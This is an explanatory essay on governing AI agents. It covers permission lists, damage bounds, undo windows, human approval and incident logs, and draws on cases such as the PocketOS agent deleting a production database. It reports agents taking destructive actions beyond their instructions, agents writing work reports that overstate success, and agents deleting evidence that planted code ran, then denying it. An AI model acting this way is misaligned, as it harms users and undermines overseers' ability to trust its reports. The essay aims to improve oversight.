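Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, says that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. If so, the data was recoverable all weekend, and most of the two-day wait was spent reaching someone who knew how to do the thirty-minute recovery. That is a good reason to name such a person in advance.

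Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many users on X thought Crane's own decisions were as much at fault as Cursor and Railway. They have a point, since PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could find it and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Crane would reply that Railway never warned him what the token could do. That excuses him from some of the blame for the token, but hardly for the backups, because the documentation he quotes describes their weakness.

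Less than four weeks later, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. Even a good backup at Railway may be inaccessible during such an outage, so a company that depends on one provider needs a copy somewhere else.

### Permitted and forbidden actions

The PocketOS agent was under instructions never to run destructive "git commands" unless the user asked. Git is a program that keeps the history of a codebase. Deleting a storage volume through a hosting company's API is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover it, although any engineer would have understood the rule's purpose.

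The usual problem with a list of forbidden actions, even one that software enforces, is that whoever writes it has to anticipate every harmful action and every way of performing it. If the billing company forbids the command that deletes a database table, the agent can still empty the table row by row or overwrite it with an old copy. The list also goes out of date whenever a vendor adds a feature.

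A list of permitted actions follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to start from no access, so the agent can't take an action that the list's author forgot to include. The billing agent's list could be short, with nothing that deletes data: search tickets, read invoices, draft a reply, open a pull request, and issue a refund.

But a list of permitted actions offers little protection if any entry is too broad. The PocketOS deletion used curl, a program developers routinely use to send requests over the internet. A list that permits curl with any address and any token permits every action those tokens authorize. "Run a script" is similarly broad, as is "query the database" if the query may also write. Entries should therefore specify the operation and its limits, such as "refund one invoice, once, up to the amount paid".

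Railway takes this approach in the service it built to connect agents to its platform, which offers only predefined tools and uses short-lived tokens. Agents can still make harmful errors within these limits, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection in writing that it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The billing agent could pay everyone twice with one permitted tool, and a tool that deletes volumes would delete the wrong one if the agent confused two names.

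A list of forbidden actions is still useful where nobody can list the permitted ones in advance. A coding agent in an isolated environment may need hundreds of commands, and allowing only twenty would make it nearly useless. The isolation prevents most of the harm such an agent could do, and a few prohibitions, such as one on changing the test results, address the risks that remain.

### A bound on the damage

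A company can't list every way in which an agent might go wrong, but it can often calculate the most that a run of errors could cost. If an agent performs at most r actions an hour, someone or something stops it within t hours of the first wrong action, and no action loses more than L dollars, then the total loss D satisfies

D ≤ r × t × L

Suppose the billing agent can issue 60 refunds an hour, no refund exceeds $40, and people take three hours to notice a problem and stop the agent. The most the company can lose is 60 × 3 × 40 = $7,200. If the company caps the agent at 20 refunds an hour and installs an alarm that stops it 30 minutes after a problem starts, the maximum loss falls to 20 × 0.5 × 40 = $400. The cap reduces the maximum loss by a factor of three and the alarm by a factor of six, so in this case faster detection helps more than slower refunds.

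The bound holds only if all three of its numbers are accurate. If the alarm messages an owner who is asleep and doesn't read it for eight hours, the capped agent can still lose 20 refunds an hour × 8 hours × $40 = $6,400. The alarm should therefore pause the agent automatically, then wake someone. The $40 must be an enforced maximum, not an average, because a single refund with a misplaced decimal point could otherwise exceed that $6,400. If three copies of the agent each have their own cap of 20, together they can issue 60 refunds an hour. Setting the cap in the payment service, which counts all refunds together, prevents this.

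A rate cap also slows legitimate refunds. At 20 an hour, the 400 refunds that customers were owed take 20 hours instead of less than seven. The cap also doesn't distinguish the second batch from the first, so the company needs a limit on the total. Ordinary software could add up what the bug overcharged, here 400 × $40 = $16,000, and the payment service could refuse any refund beyond that amount. The 401st refund would then fail at any speed. This addresses much of Huang's complaint about harm that builds up from permitted operations. The total must come from the invoices. If it came from the support lead's list, and the list named every customer twice, the limit would be $32,000 and wouldn't block any of the duplicate refunds.

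For some actions, the rate and the detection time hardly matter. An agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. That is about 466 files a second, too fast for a person to interrupt. At PocketOS, the agent caused the loss with one action. In such cases the company has to reduce L, the loss from each action, and the best way is to make the action reversible.

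### Actions that someone can undo

Whether someone can undo an action depends partly on how the agent performs it. Until April 2026, a Railway volume deleted from the dashboard could be restored for two days, but one deleted through the API could not be restored at all. People mostly use dashboards and agents mostly call APIs, so agents were more likely to use the irreversible method. Abdelwahab now recommends making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

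An undo period must last longer than it takes someone to notice the mistake. A 48-hour period that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, possibly before anyone is back at work. That would have been long enough for PocketOS, whose systems failed within seconds, but the billing company might not notice that last year's tax records are missing until the spring. The agent's credential must also not let it shorten the undo period.

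The billing agent's actions differ in how easily they can be undone. If it labels a ticket wrongly or opens a bad pull request, someone can correct the mistake in a few minutes, so it can do these things freely as long as a log records them. A refund is harder to undo because the customer may have spent the money by the time the company asks for it back. If the company held each refund for an hour and an alarm stopped the agent and the queue after 30 minutes, every wrong refund would still be waiting, and the company would lose almost nothing. Deleting invoices or writing to all customers at once is practically irreversible, so the agent should either lack these actions or need a person's approval for each.

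Delay is sometimes the wrong choice. A company needs to revoke a leaked password immediately, and it should not keep a hidden copy of personal data that a customer has asked it to erase. An agent that keeps a service running may do more harm by waiting than by acting. The team that runs the target system has to decide whether to delay each action, preferably together with the person who would have to repair any damage.

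### Widening an agent's autonomy

A tightly limited agent may not be worth having. If the billing agent can issue only 20 small refunds an hour and everything else waits for a colleague, the support team may find it quicker to do the work by hand. People also get around limits that slow them down, perhaps by temporarily lending the agent a stronger credential. Still, many companies can't realistically give up on agents. Days after losing his database, Crane told ABC News that he was still "extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day.

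Advocates of tight limits can reply that the limits need not be permanent. A company can start an agent with few powers and add more as it accumulates a record of correct work, as a bank might do with a new loan officer. The billing agent could move through these stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the company checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Prepare refunds that a person sends | How often the person has to correct them |
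| Small batches | Send up to 20 refunds an hour of at most $40, after an hour's delay | Whether each batch matches the invoices |
| Large batches | Send up to 60 an hour, within a total that other software calculates | Whether alarms and the stop control worked when someone tested them |

An agent's record has to be long enough to show that its error rate is low. If an agent completes n independent tasks without an error, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on its true error rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. An agent with error rate p has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of completing all n tasks without an error, and setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. Thirty error-free tasks are therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%, and 300 with one of about 1%.

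The tasks also have to be independent. If a model misunderstands a request to issue 400 refunds, it may get all 400 wrong, so the batch counts as roughly one task. A company with 10,000 correct refunds may have evidence from only 25 batches of this size.

No record accumulates unless someone can tell whether a task went well. Huang describes a proposal from Google DeepMind that nobody should delegate a task to an agent unless software can verify the outcome. Refunds meet this standard fairly easily because a program can compare payments with invoices every morning, but replies to angry customers don't, so someone would have to read a sample of them. Evidence from vendors is often not much help. Huang cites the MIT AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 leading agents, which found no disclosed internal safety evaluations for 25 of them.

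A good record shows only how an agent behaves in the conditions where it earned that record. Yue's agent had earned her trust on the toy inbox, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, but that inbox was too small to trigger the compaction that lost her instruction. Lemkin's agent had behaved acceptably for eight days before it deleted the database. Before the billing agent moves from batches of 20 to batches of 400, the builders should test it in staging on 400 invoices with a slow payment service. A new model, a new tool or a rewritten set of instructions makes it a different agent, so any of these changes should send it back at least one stage.

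At the billing company, the agent's owner could propose each promotion, and the head of finance could accept or refuse it. The platform team would then change the caps. Moving the agent down a stage should not require a meeting. Anyone who can stop the agent should also be able to return it to drafting, and it should return there automatically after an unexplained error.

A good track record is a poor reason to let an agent take irreversible actions. An error rate of 1% may be tolerable for refunds with a low cap and an hour's delay, but not for deleting databases, where a single error could cause permanent data loss. Even if the billing agent handles thousands of refunds reliably, it doesn't need a credential that can delete the billing database.

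## What human approval can and cannot secure

After the double refund, the easiest reform for the billing company to announce is to require a person to approve everything the agent does. Amazon began requiring peer review for production access after its thirteen-hour outage. The billing company's builders can set up the approval step in an afternoon. The harness holds each tool call until someone presses a button, then logs that person's name. But the name shows only who pressed the button. Whether that person should answer for the result depends on what they could have known and done at the time.

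### When an approver becomes answerable

It is fair to hold someone to account for an approval if four conditions are met:

- **Information.** The approver can see, or quickly find out, what the action will change, for whom, and whether anyone can undo it.
- **Competence.** The approver can tell a right action of this type from a wrong one.
- **Time.** The approver can make a real check at the rate at which requests arrive.
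- **Power to refuse.** The approver can say no without suffering for it, and the action then doesn't happen.

These conditions follow from the two excuses that Thompson accepts, ignorance and compulsion. An approver who lacks information or competence acts in ignorance, and one who lacks time or the power to refuse is under something close to compulsion. Negligent ignorance is no excuse, so an approver is at fault if he could have opened the invoice and didn't bother, or if he has known for weeks that he can't judge the requests but has told nobody.

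An approver who has all four is still accountable only for the check. The builders have to explain why the agent proposed a bad action, and the owner has to explain why it was able to do so. If one of the four is missing, the head of finance should first question whoever set up the approval step, because that person chose the approver, the screen and the pace.

### The forty-seventh request

Suppose the company sends the agent's requests to an engineer who has his own work to do. Late in the afternoon, he receives the forty-seventh request of the day. His screen shows an invoice number, an amount of $40, the model's reason ("Customer overcharged, refund due"), and two buttons.

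The screen doesn't show that the customer already received the same $40 refund an hour ago. The engineer could find this out from the payment service, but nothing on the screen prompts him to check. The model's stated reason doesn't help, because the model would give the same reason if it had mistaken a missing confirmation for a failed refund.

He is also the wrong person to ask. He would recognise a destructive database command at a glance, but he doesn't know the refund policy, and a clerk in billing operations does.

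A proper check takes perhaps five minutes, so checking all 47 requests would take nearly four hours, and nobody has reduced the approver's other work to make time for it. If he can spare one hour, he has about 77 seconds for each request.

The support lead can refuse the model's requests, but he is under pressure to approve them. He is waiting for the refunds, and after he refused two requests last month that turned out to be correct, his manager asked him to be more pragmatic. The harness also lets the model reword a refused request and submit it again, so a refusal may only lead to another request.

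If an agent issues a duplicate refund, the engineer who approved it should have to explain why he did. "I had no way to tell" would be a good answer if he had said so before. The agent's owner should then have to explain why they let the approvals go to someone who couldn't judge them.

The company could repair the approval step by sending requests to the billing clerk, showing the amount already refunded next to the amount owed, limiting the number of requests per day, and stopping the task after a refusal until the owner has reviewed it. But once the screen can show that an invoice has already been refunded, ordinary software can use the same data to reject a second refund without human approval. Human approval is most useful for decisions that no program could make, such as whether to give a refund to a loyal customer with a weak case.

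### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets similar conditions for organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

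The duty falls on the organisation, not the overseer, which fits the view that whoever sets up an approval has to make it workable. Competence and authority match two of the four conditions. The paragraph does not mention time or information, though a court could perhaps read both into "support".

No company has to comply with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for the other group, mainly AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

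The billing agent is probably not high-risk, since it refunds businesses for a software subscription. If the company used another agent to rank job applicants, that agent would almost certainly be high-risk. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that teams tend to treat an organisation chart as sufficient proof of human oversight. A chart can show whom the engineer reports to, but not whether he understands the refund policy.

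### The moral crumple zone

If the forty-seventh refund an engineer approves is a duplicate, the log will show the engineer's name, the time and the word "approved". Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human in an automated system can protect the technology the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver. That person tends to take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, while the reputations of the system and its designers stay intact.

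One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators relied on the light and received much of the blame. The engineer's screen has the same defect, because it shows what the agent requested and not what the customer received.

An approval step can create a crumple zone. Before the step was added, people would have asked who built the agent and who let it pay out money. Now they can more easily blame the approver named in the log. A manager who adds an approver and changes nothing else has moved the blame, intentionally or not, without making an error much less likely.

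The idea can also become an excuse. A reviewer who has time and the full payment history, but approves a duplicate payment without reading it, cannot fairly blame the system.

Experiments suggest that people tend to hold the human responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 online participants. Each participant read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank and had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system. The story didn't say which member had caused the mistake. Participants then used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate or divide the responsibility.

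Participants assigned the human roughly 7 to 14 more points of responsibility when the teammate was an AI system rather than a person. The gap was largest in a study where participants judged somebody else, giving an employee about 65 points if he worked with AI and 51 if he worked with a colleague. It was nearly as large for a minor filing error as for falsified financial information. Participants who imagined themselves as the employee also took more responsibility when working with AI, although people usually prefer to shift blame away from themselves.

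Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI system as less free to choose than a human colleague, and this difference accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that measured it. The studies have clear limits because the bank was imaginary, nobody's job was at stake, and the researchers did not preregister their predictions.

The participants were partly right, because an AI system can't answer for a mistake, so more of the responsibility has to go to people. But the sliders let them assign responsibility only to the human in the team and the teammate, not to the manager who had paired the two or whoever had built the system. An incident report that lists only the agent and its approver has the same fault.

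### How a label can weaken the check

A second experiment, the one behind the earlier warning against treating agents as colleagues, appears to point the other way. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in HR and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation chart or a chart of its workflows.

About a week later, the managers received five documents with planted errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. HR managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budgets. Everyone in the same field received the same documents, but the stated source varied. A third of the managers read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, a third that the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee they supervised, and a third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee. The analysis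 covers the 813 managers who finished and passed an attention check.

Across all managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Among managers whose organisation charts already included AI agents, the "AI employee" label lowered scores for finding errors by 7 points, or 16%, compared with the "AI tool" label. The score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of flags that were correct. The share of errors caught also fell by about 7 points, from 37%. These managers' requests for further review rose by 22 points, or 44%.

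The extra requests were not necessarily a failure. Managers earned money for requesting a review when they had missed most of the errors and lost money for requesting one they didn't need. In this group, the "AI employee" label seems to have made the requests more accurate. Even so, a company would have to pay a second person to catch errors the first should have caught. When a further review cost them nothing, nearly all managers asked for one, so if a company adds a second approver at no cost to the first, the first may rely on the second.

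These managers also took less responsibility when the drafter was an "AI employee". Asked to divide 100 points of responsibility, they assigned about 9 fewer to themselves and 8 more to the AI system. Participants in the study by Nyilasy and colleagues were judging something different, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

| | Nyilasy and colleagues | Wiles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
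| Who judged | Online participants | HR and finance managers |
| Whom they judged | An employee in an imagined team, or themselves in that role | Themselves, as reviewers of documents |
| What they knew | An audit had found a harmful mistake by the team | They had just reviewed drafts, and no harm had followed |
| Whom they could choose | The human or the teammate | Themselves, their team, their leaders or the AI system |
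| What differed | AI teammate or human teammate | AI tool, AI employee or human employee |

These differences don't fully resolve the conflict. Where agents were already on the organization chart, managers also took less responsibility for the work of an "AI employee" than for that of a human one, the reverse of what Nyilasy and colleagues' findings would suggest. Perceived autonomy might explain both results, though neither group tested this. If people take on more responsibility because an AI system seems to have little freedom, then giving it a name, a job title and a place on the chart could make it seem freer and shift some of the responsibility back to it.

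The results from Wiles and colleagues warrant caution. If the 23% held among the managers who finished, the important group had fewer than 200 people, spread over three labels. The evidence that they shifted responsibility is also weaker than the evidence that they missed errors. Wiles and colleagues describe their March 2026 draft as preliminary, and none of the managers was reviewing code or live refunds. Still, the billing company can easily apply the remedy by calling its agent "the refund tool" on the approval screen and putting the owner's name beside it.

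Together, the experiments suggest that when the engineer approves requests from a "digital colleague", he may feel that the agent shares the responsibility, but other people may well put most of it on him after the error.

### Attention runs out

If feeling less responsible makes people check less, then making them answerable should help. An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), supports this. Participants worked with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Automation bias led them to miss problems the aid had not pointed out, or to follow its advice even when better information contradicted it. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors.

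The engineer may check more carefully if he knows that the head of finance will ask him about his approvals, but this depends on what she asks. If his manager measures only how quickly he clears the queue, he is accountable only for speed. Accountability also doesn't help him notice an earlier refund that isn't on his screen.

People who are accountable for an agent's actions can still tire of reviewing them. Coding agents ask permission to run commands so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

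Anthropic tested how often people notice dangerous commands in permission requests. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and in each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request ran nothing dangerous. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. By that measure, an engineer's approval offers very little protection after dozens of earlier requests.

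An automated check by a second model blocked 89% of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, letting 116 through, and its performance did not decline over a session. These results call for some caution because they support Anthropic's decision in August to make the check the default for many of its customers. The testers were also not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

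People who tire of approving requests often stop doing it. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Even if a company's policy says that a human approves every action, many of its engineers may no longer be doing so.

If the billing company replaces the engineer with an automated check, no approver's name appears in the log. The agent's owner is then accountable for choosing the check, and the builders are accountable for testing it on the company's own mistakes. This testing matters because a duplicate refund, unlike a dangerous command, doesn't look wrong on its own.

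### Approving steps and approving sequences

On a screen that shows one refund at a time, the 401st refund looks the same as the first, so even an alert approver with good information about each request could have let the double refund through. Each payment looked right and only the total was wrong, which is the pattern Huang describes.

Requiring human approval above a certain amount doesn't limit the total an agent can pay out. If a company requires approval for any refund above $100, the agent can still pay out $16,000 in $40 refunds without anyone's approval. This can happen even if no one intends to evade the rule, because refund requests naturally come in small amounts.

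People seem to judge an agent's proposed work better when they see the whole plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests for single permissions. The difference suggests that users read plans before they answer. It doesn't prove that they catch more dangers in plans, since a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or because they have changed their mind.

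The billing agent could give a clerk a single plan to approve, "Refund 400 invoices, once each, $16,000 in total", and show beside it the total overcharge caused by the bug, which other software had calculated from the invoices. The clerk could check that in five minutes. If the support lead had pasted in two overlapping lists, the plan would list 800 refunds totaling $32,000, and the clerk would see that this was double the amount owed.

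An approved plan does not by itself constrain the agent, which may depart from it at step 300. The approval therefore has to set an enforced limit. Once the clerk approves the plan, the payment service should accept only the 400 approved invoice numbers, once each. Otherwise the agent may do something the clerk did not approve, and it would be unfair to hold the clerk accountable for that.

### Code review under pressure

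Code review is a form of approval that software companies have long used. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a mid-sized software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. Some of that increase would have happened without AI, and the main estimate is that AI raised the rate by a factor of 1.46. The number of developers also grew, so the total number of pull requests more than tripled. The number of reviewers grew by half, so each had about twice as many changes to read.

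| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra changes received either approval without comment or no human approval.

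The share of changes that someone later had to undo stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging a change written by AI. Automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the lost human reviews may never have caught much. But He and colleagues stress that these measures miss incidents, hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. The figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence about slow damage.

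All code received less review because of the total volume of changes. Reviewers were not especially lenient towards AI. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging.

Other data broadly agree. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations and finds that human reviewers now write fewer comments per thousand lines on every type of change. Changes written with AI were less likely to get a review, typically by 8 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) covers, 79% of merged changes that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Volunteers run many such projects, so that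 figure is weak evidence about review at a payroll company.

He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Otherwise tired reviewers end up making that decision themselves by approving changes they haven't read. At the billing company, a change to the colour of a button could skip human review, but a change to the code that calculates refunds should go to a reviewer who has an hour free of other work.

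### When an approval is worth its cost

Whether a particular approval is worthwhile depends on four numbers. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, c the share of wrong actions that the approver catches, and k the cost of a check. Without approval, the expected loss per action is p × L. With approval, it is (1 − c) × p × L, plus k for the check. Approval therefore pays when

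c × p × L > k

Suppose the agent proposes a change to the production database. A wrong change would cost $50,000, one change in 500 is wrong, and an attentive engineer catches 60% of the wrong ones. Having the engineer review each change saves an average of 0.6 × 0.002 × $50,000 = $60. The review takes five minutes, which costs $5 at $60 an hour, so the company should ask for it.

For a $40 refund with a 1% error rate, the same engineer's check saves $0.24 on average (0.6 × 0.01 × $40) and still costs $5. An approver who caught every error would save only $0.40.

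The result changes if the company approves whole batches. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all 400 refunds are wrong together, as when the model repeats a batch. One $5 check of the batch saves, on average, 0.6 × 0.01 × $16,000 = $96. Checking every refund separately would save the same $96 but cost $2,000.

A catch rate of 60% is optimistic. The managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues caught about 40% of the planted errors, even though finding errors was their whole task. At the 13.6% rate that Anthropic's testers achieved, the check on the database change saves $13.60. At the 5% rate they achieved after 50 requests, it saves $5, which is what it costs. So the 46 trivial requests waste the engineer's time and also make him less likely to stop the important one that follows.

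The company should include more than wages in k. It should also count the eight-hour delay to a customer whose overnight refund waits until morning for an approver, and the loss when an approver wrongly refuses a good action. L should include losses to other people, such as a customer whose rent payment bounces when the company takes its money back. The formula also uses averages, which are a poor guide if one error could close the business. It would have been sensible for PocketOS to pay far more than the expected saving to have someone review a request to delete its only database.

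Cheaper protections should be in place before a company relies on human approval. If the payment service holds each refund for an hour and rejects duplicates, both p and L fall, and an approval step that used to be worthwhile may no longer be. In *The Integrator Advantage*, a position paper on agents in smaller companies, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) suggest letting an agent complete narrow standard cases alone once it has a stable record, and sending every deviation to a person. The billing agent would then issue refunds that match an overcharged invoice and send those with no match to the clerk. A clerk who sees only odd cases may forget what a normal one looks like, so she should also review a few routine refunds.

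Companies rarely know what share of wrong requests their approvers catch, but they can measure it as Anthropic did. A few times a month, the builders can put a wrong request in the queue, such as a second refund on a paid invoice, and make sure that approving it pays nothing. The approvers should know about the tests but not when they will happen. If they miss most of the planted requests, the approval step doesn't work, and the agent's owner should shorten the queue or improve the screen before she questions anyone's diligence.

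## Finding and naming the cause of a failure

Even a good approval step lets some errors through, and someone then has to work out what went wrong. The morning after the double refund, the payment service lists 800 payments of $40, each to a real customer. The list would look the same whether the model misread a slow response from the payment service, worked from a stale copy of the database or followed a request that listed every customer twice. An investigator needs records that the company was already keeping that night to tell these causes apart.

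### The records an investigation needs

| Record | What nobody can establish about the double refund without it |
|---|---|
| Who asked, and in what words | Whether the support lead's request named each customer twice |
| The model version and the instructions in force | Whether a vendor's update or a builder's edit had changed the agent's behaviour since the last correct batch |
| What the agent read | Whether the database copy was out of date, or a ticket contained a hostile instruction |
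| Each tool call and the reply to it | Whether the payment service confirmed the first batch before the agent sent the second |
| Each approval | Whether anyone agreed to 800 refunds, and what their screen showed |
| The credential behind each call, and what it allowed | Whether the agent used its refund token or a stray administrator's key |

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a similar set of records. The system that runs the agent would store the agent's objectives, permissions and configuration at the start, then its actions, its sources and every human approval or override. Cheng, Cheng and Siu illustrate the framework with an email agent but have not tested it in live use. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) found demand for such records among people who oversee AI in large companies.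 Of 370 executives, 76% rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical, and interviewees also wanted to know which permissions were active when the agent acted. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and their survey did not test whether the records help.

The log has to keep the rows that the agent's query returned. An entry such as "queried the billing database at 23:00" is not enough, because the agent's copy of the database refreshes at midnight and the same query returns different rows the next morning. The log also has to record the permissions the agent's credential had that night, since the platform team will probably narrow them within hours, and afterwards nobody could show what the agent had been able to access.

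Keeping everything the agent reads creates a second copy of customers' invoices and bank details, so the company should restrict access to it. The owner could see the list of actions every day, but the full text would stay locked until someone opens an investigation.

The harness and the target systems, not the agent, should write the records used to find the cause of a failure. In the experiments reported in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), coding agents ran planted code in 62 trials. The code left a marker file, but in ten of those trials the agent had deleted or overwritten it by the end. An investigator with only the files would have missed what had happened, but the researchers could tell because they had separate logs.

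### Why a rerun may not repeat the error

The builders may want to rerun the same request and watch what the agent does. They have to do this in staging, since in production it might refund everyone a third time. If the second run goes well, that is only limited evidence about what caused the failure, because the agent may act differently on the same request.

The first run has usually changed the conditions for the next one. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes an ordinary program, with no language model, that retired a rack of servers by listing the rack's active machines and then erasing their disks. It erased the disks, but a later step failed, so engineers ran it again. The rack now had no active machines, so the list was empty. A bug made the program treat an empty list as "no filter", and within minutes it had erased every machine of that type worldwide. Google needed two days to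 reinstall them. The billing agent's conditions have changed too, because the invoices now show refunds, the payment service may be fast again, and the database copy is up to date.

The model is itself a source of variation, because it normally picks each word partly by chance. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites research that found that even the setting meant to remove chance does not make a model's output fully repeatable. The paper also notes that a model's behaviour can drift between versions offered under the same name. A log that records only the product name may therefore refer to a model that no longer exists.

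Suppose the model repeats a batch in one of every 50 runs under the conditions of that night. The chance that 20 reruns all go well is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The builders would need about 150 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

Full records allow a better test than a rerun. Investigators can give the model exactly the text it had read just before the 401st refund, with no tools connected, and see what it proposes in 100 attempts. They then change one thing, such as adding the missing confirmations, and repeat the test. If the model proposes a duplicate refund 30 times without the confirmations and never with them, the slow payment service was very probably a cause. This test works only while the vendor still offers that version of the model.

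### The agent's own explanation

After the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database, it wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. The billing agent might confess just as readily: "I took the missing confirmations for failures and sent the refunds again. I should have checked." The head of finance should be wary of both the agent's account of what happened and its explanation of why.

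Agents' accounts of what they did are short and often wrong in places. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final reports with logs of real coding sessions drawn from SWE-chat, a collection of 5,851 sessions. A typical session contained 59 actions, and its report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Any summary leaves things out, but when an agent had departed from its announced plan, its report tended to resemble that plan more than the actions it took. An agent that goes wrong may well have left its plan, so its summary could be least useful when an investigator most needs it. The comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, and does not show that the reports got outcomes wrong.

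*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked the claims in 435 reports from SWE-chat and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. It also examined a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn after a developer challenged them. Most of these overstated success, but 25 of the 339 that the researchers could classify presented an unproven cause as established. In one session, an audio program was silent, and an assessment that the agent had delegated suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. The agent's final report stated as fact that the component carried no audio data, although nobody had established that the component was the cause.

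An admission of failure may deserve more trust than a claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine reports that contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure did so falsely, though by the 3/n rule the true error rate for such reports could still be as high as about 14%. Agents also don't always admit what happened. In the experiments with planted code, some final reports mentioned the security problem but falsely denied that the code had run.

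An agent's explanation of why it made an error is harder to check than its account of what it did. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) sets two conditions for trusting a model's testimony about itself. The testimony must match the model's behaviour, and the model must give it *because* it is true. A model that has learnt from thousands of human incident reports can give a plausible reason for a double payment without any access to its own internal processes. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a self-report as introspection only if the model's internal states helped to cause it, and treats at least some other self-reports as mimicry of people.

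An agent's self-report can depend heavily on how the question is worded, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. If an engineer asks, "Why did you ignore the slow payment service?", the agent may apologise for ignoring it even when the real fault was a duplicated list. The reasoning that a model writes between tool calls can also misrepresent how the model reached its decision, as *Introspective Coupling* (2026) notes. It is still worth keeping, and Elsayed and Jones's interviewees value it for debugging.

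People's explanations of their own decisions can also be unreliable. In experiments on "choice blindness", people explained choices they had never made, and these explanations differed little from those they gave for their real choices. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses this work and concludes that verbal reports can still be useful evidence, depending on what they are about and how they were obtained. People can often report what they were attending to, even when they can't report why they decided as they did. The unreliability of people's explanations is a good reason to check the support lead's account against the log too, but it doesn't make the agent's account any more reliable.

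Models' self-reports may also improve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites studies in which training made them more faithful, and *Introspective Coupling* presents evidence that a model trained to explain itself can describe its own behaviour better than the explanations it learnt from. But a company that buys its model usually can't tell whether the vendor has trained it this way.

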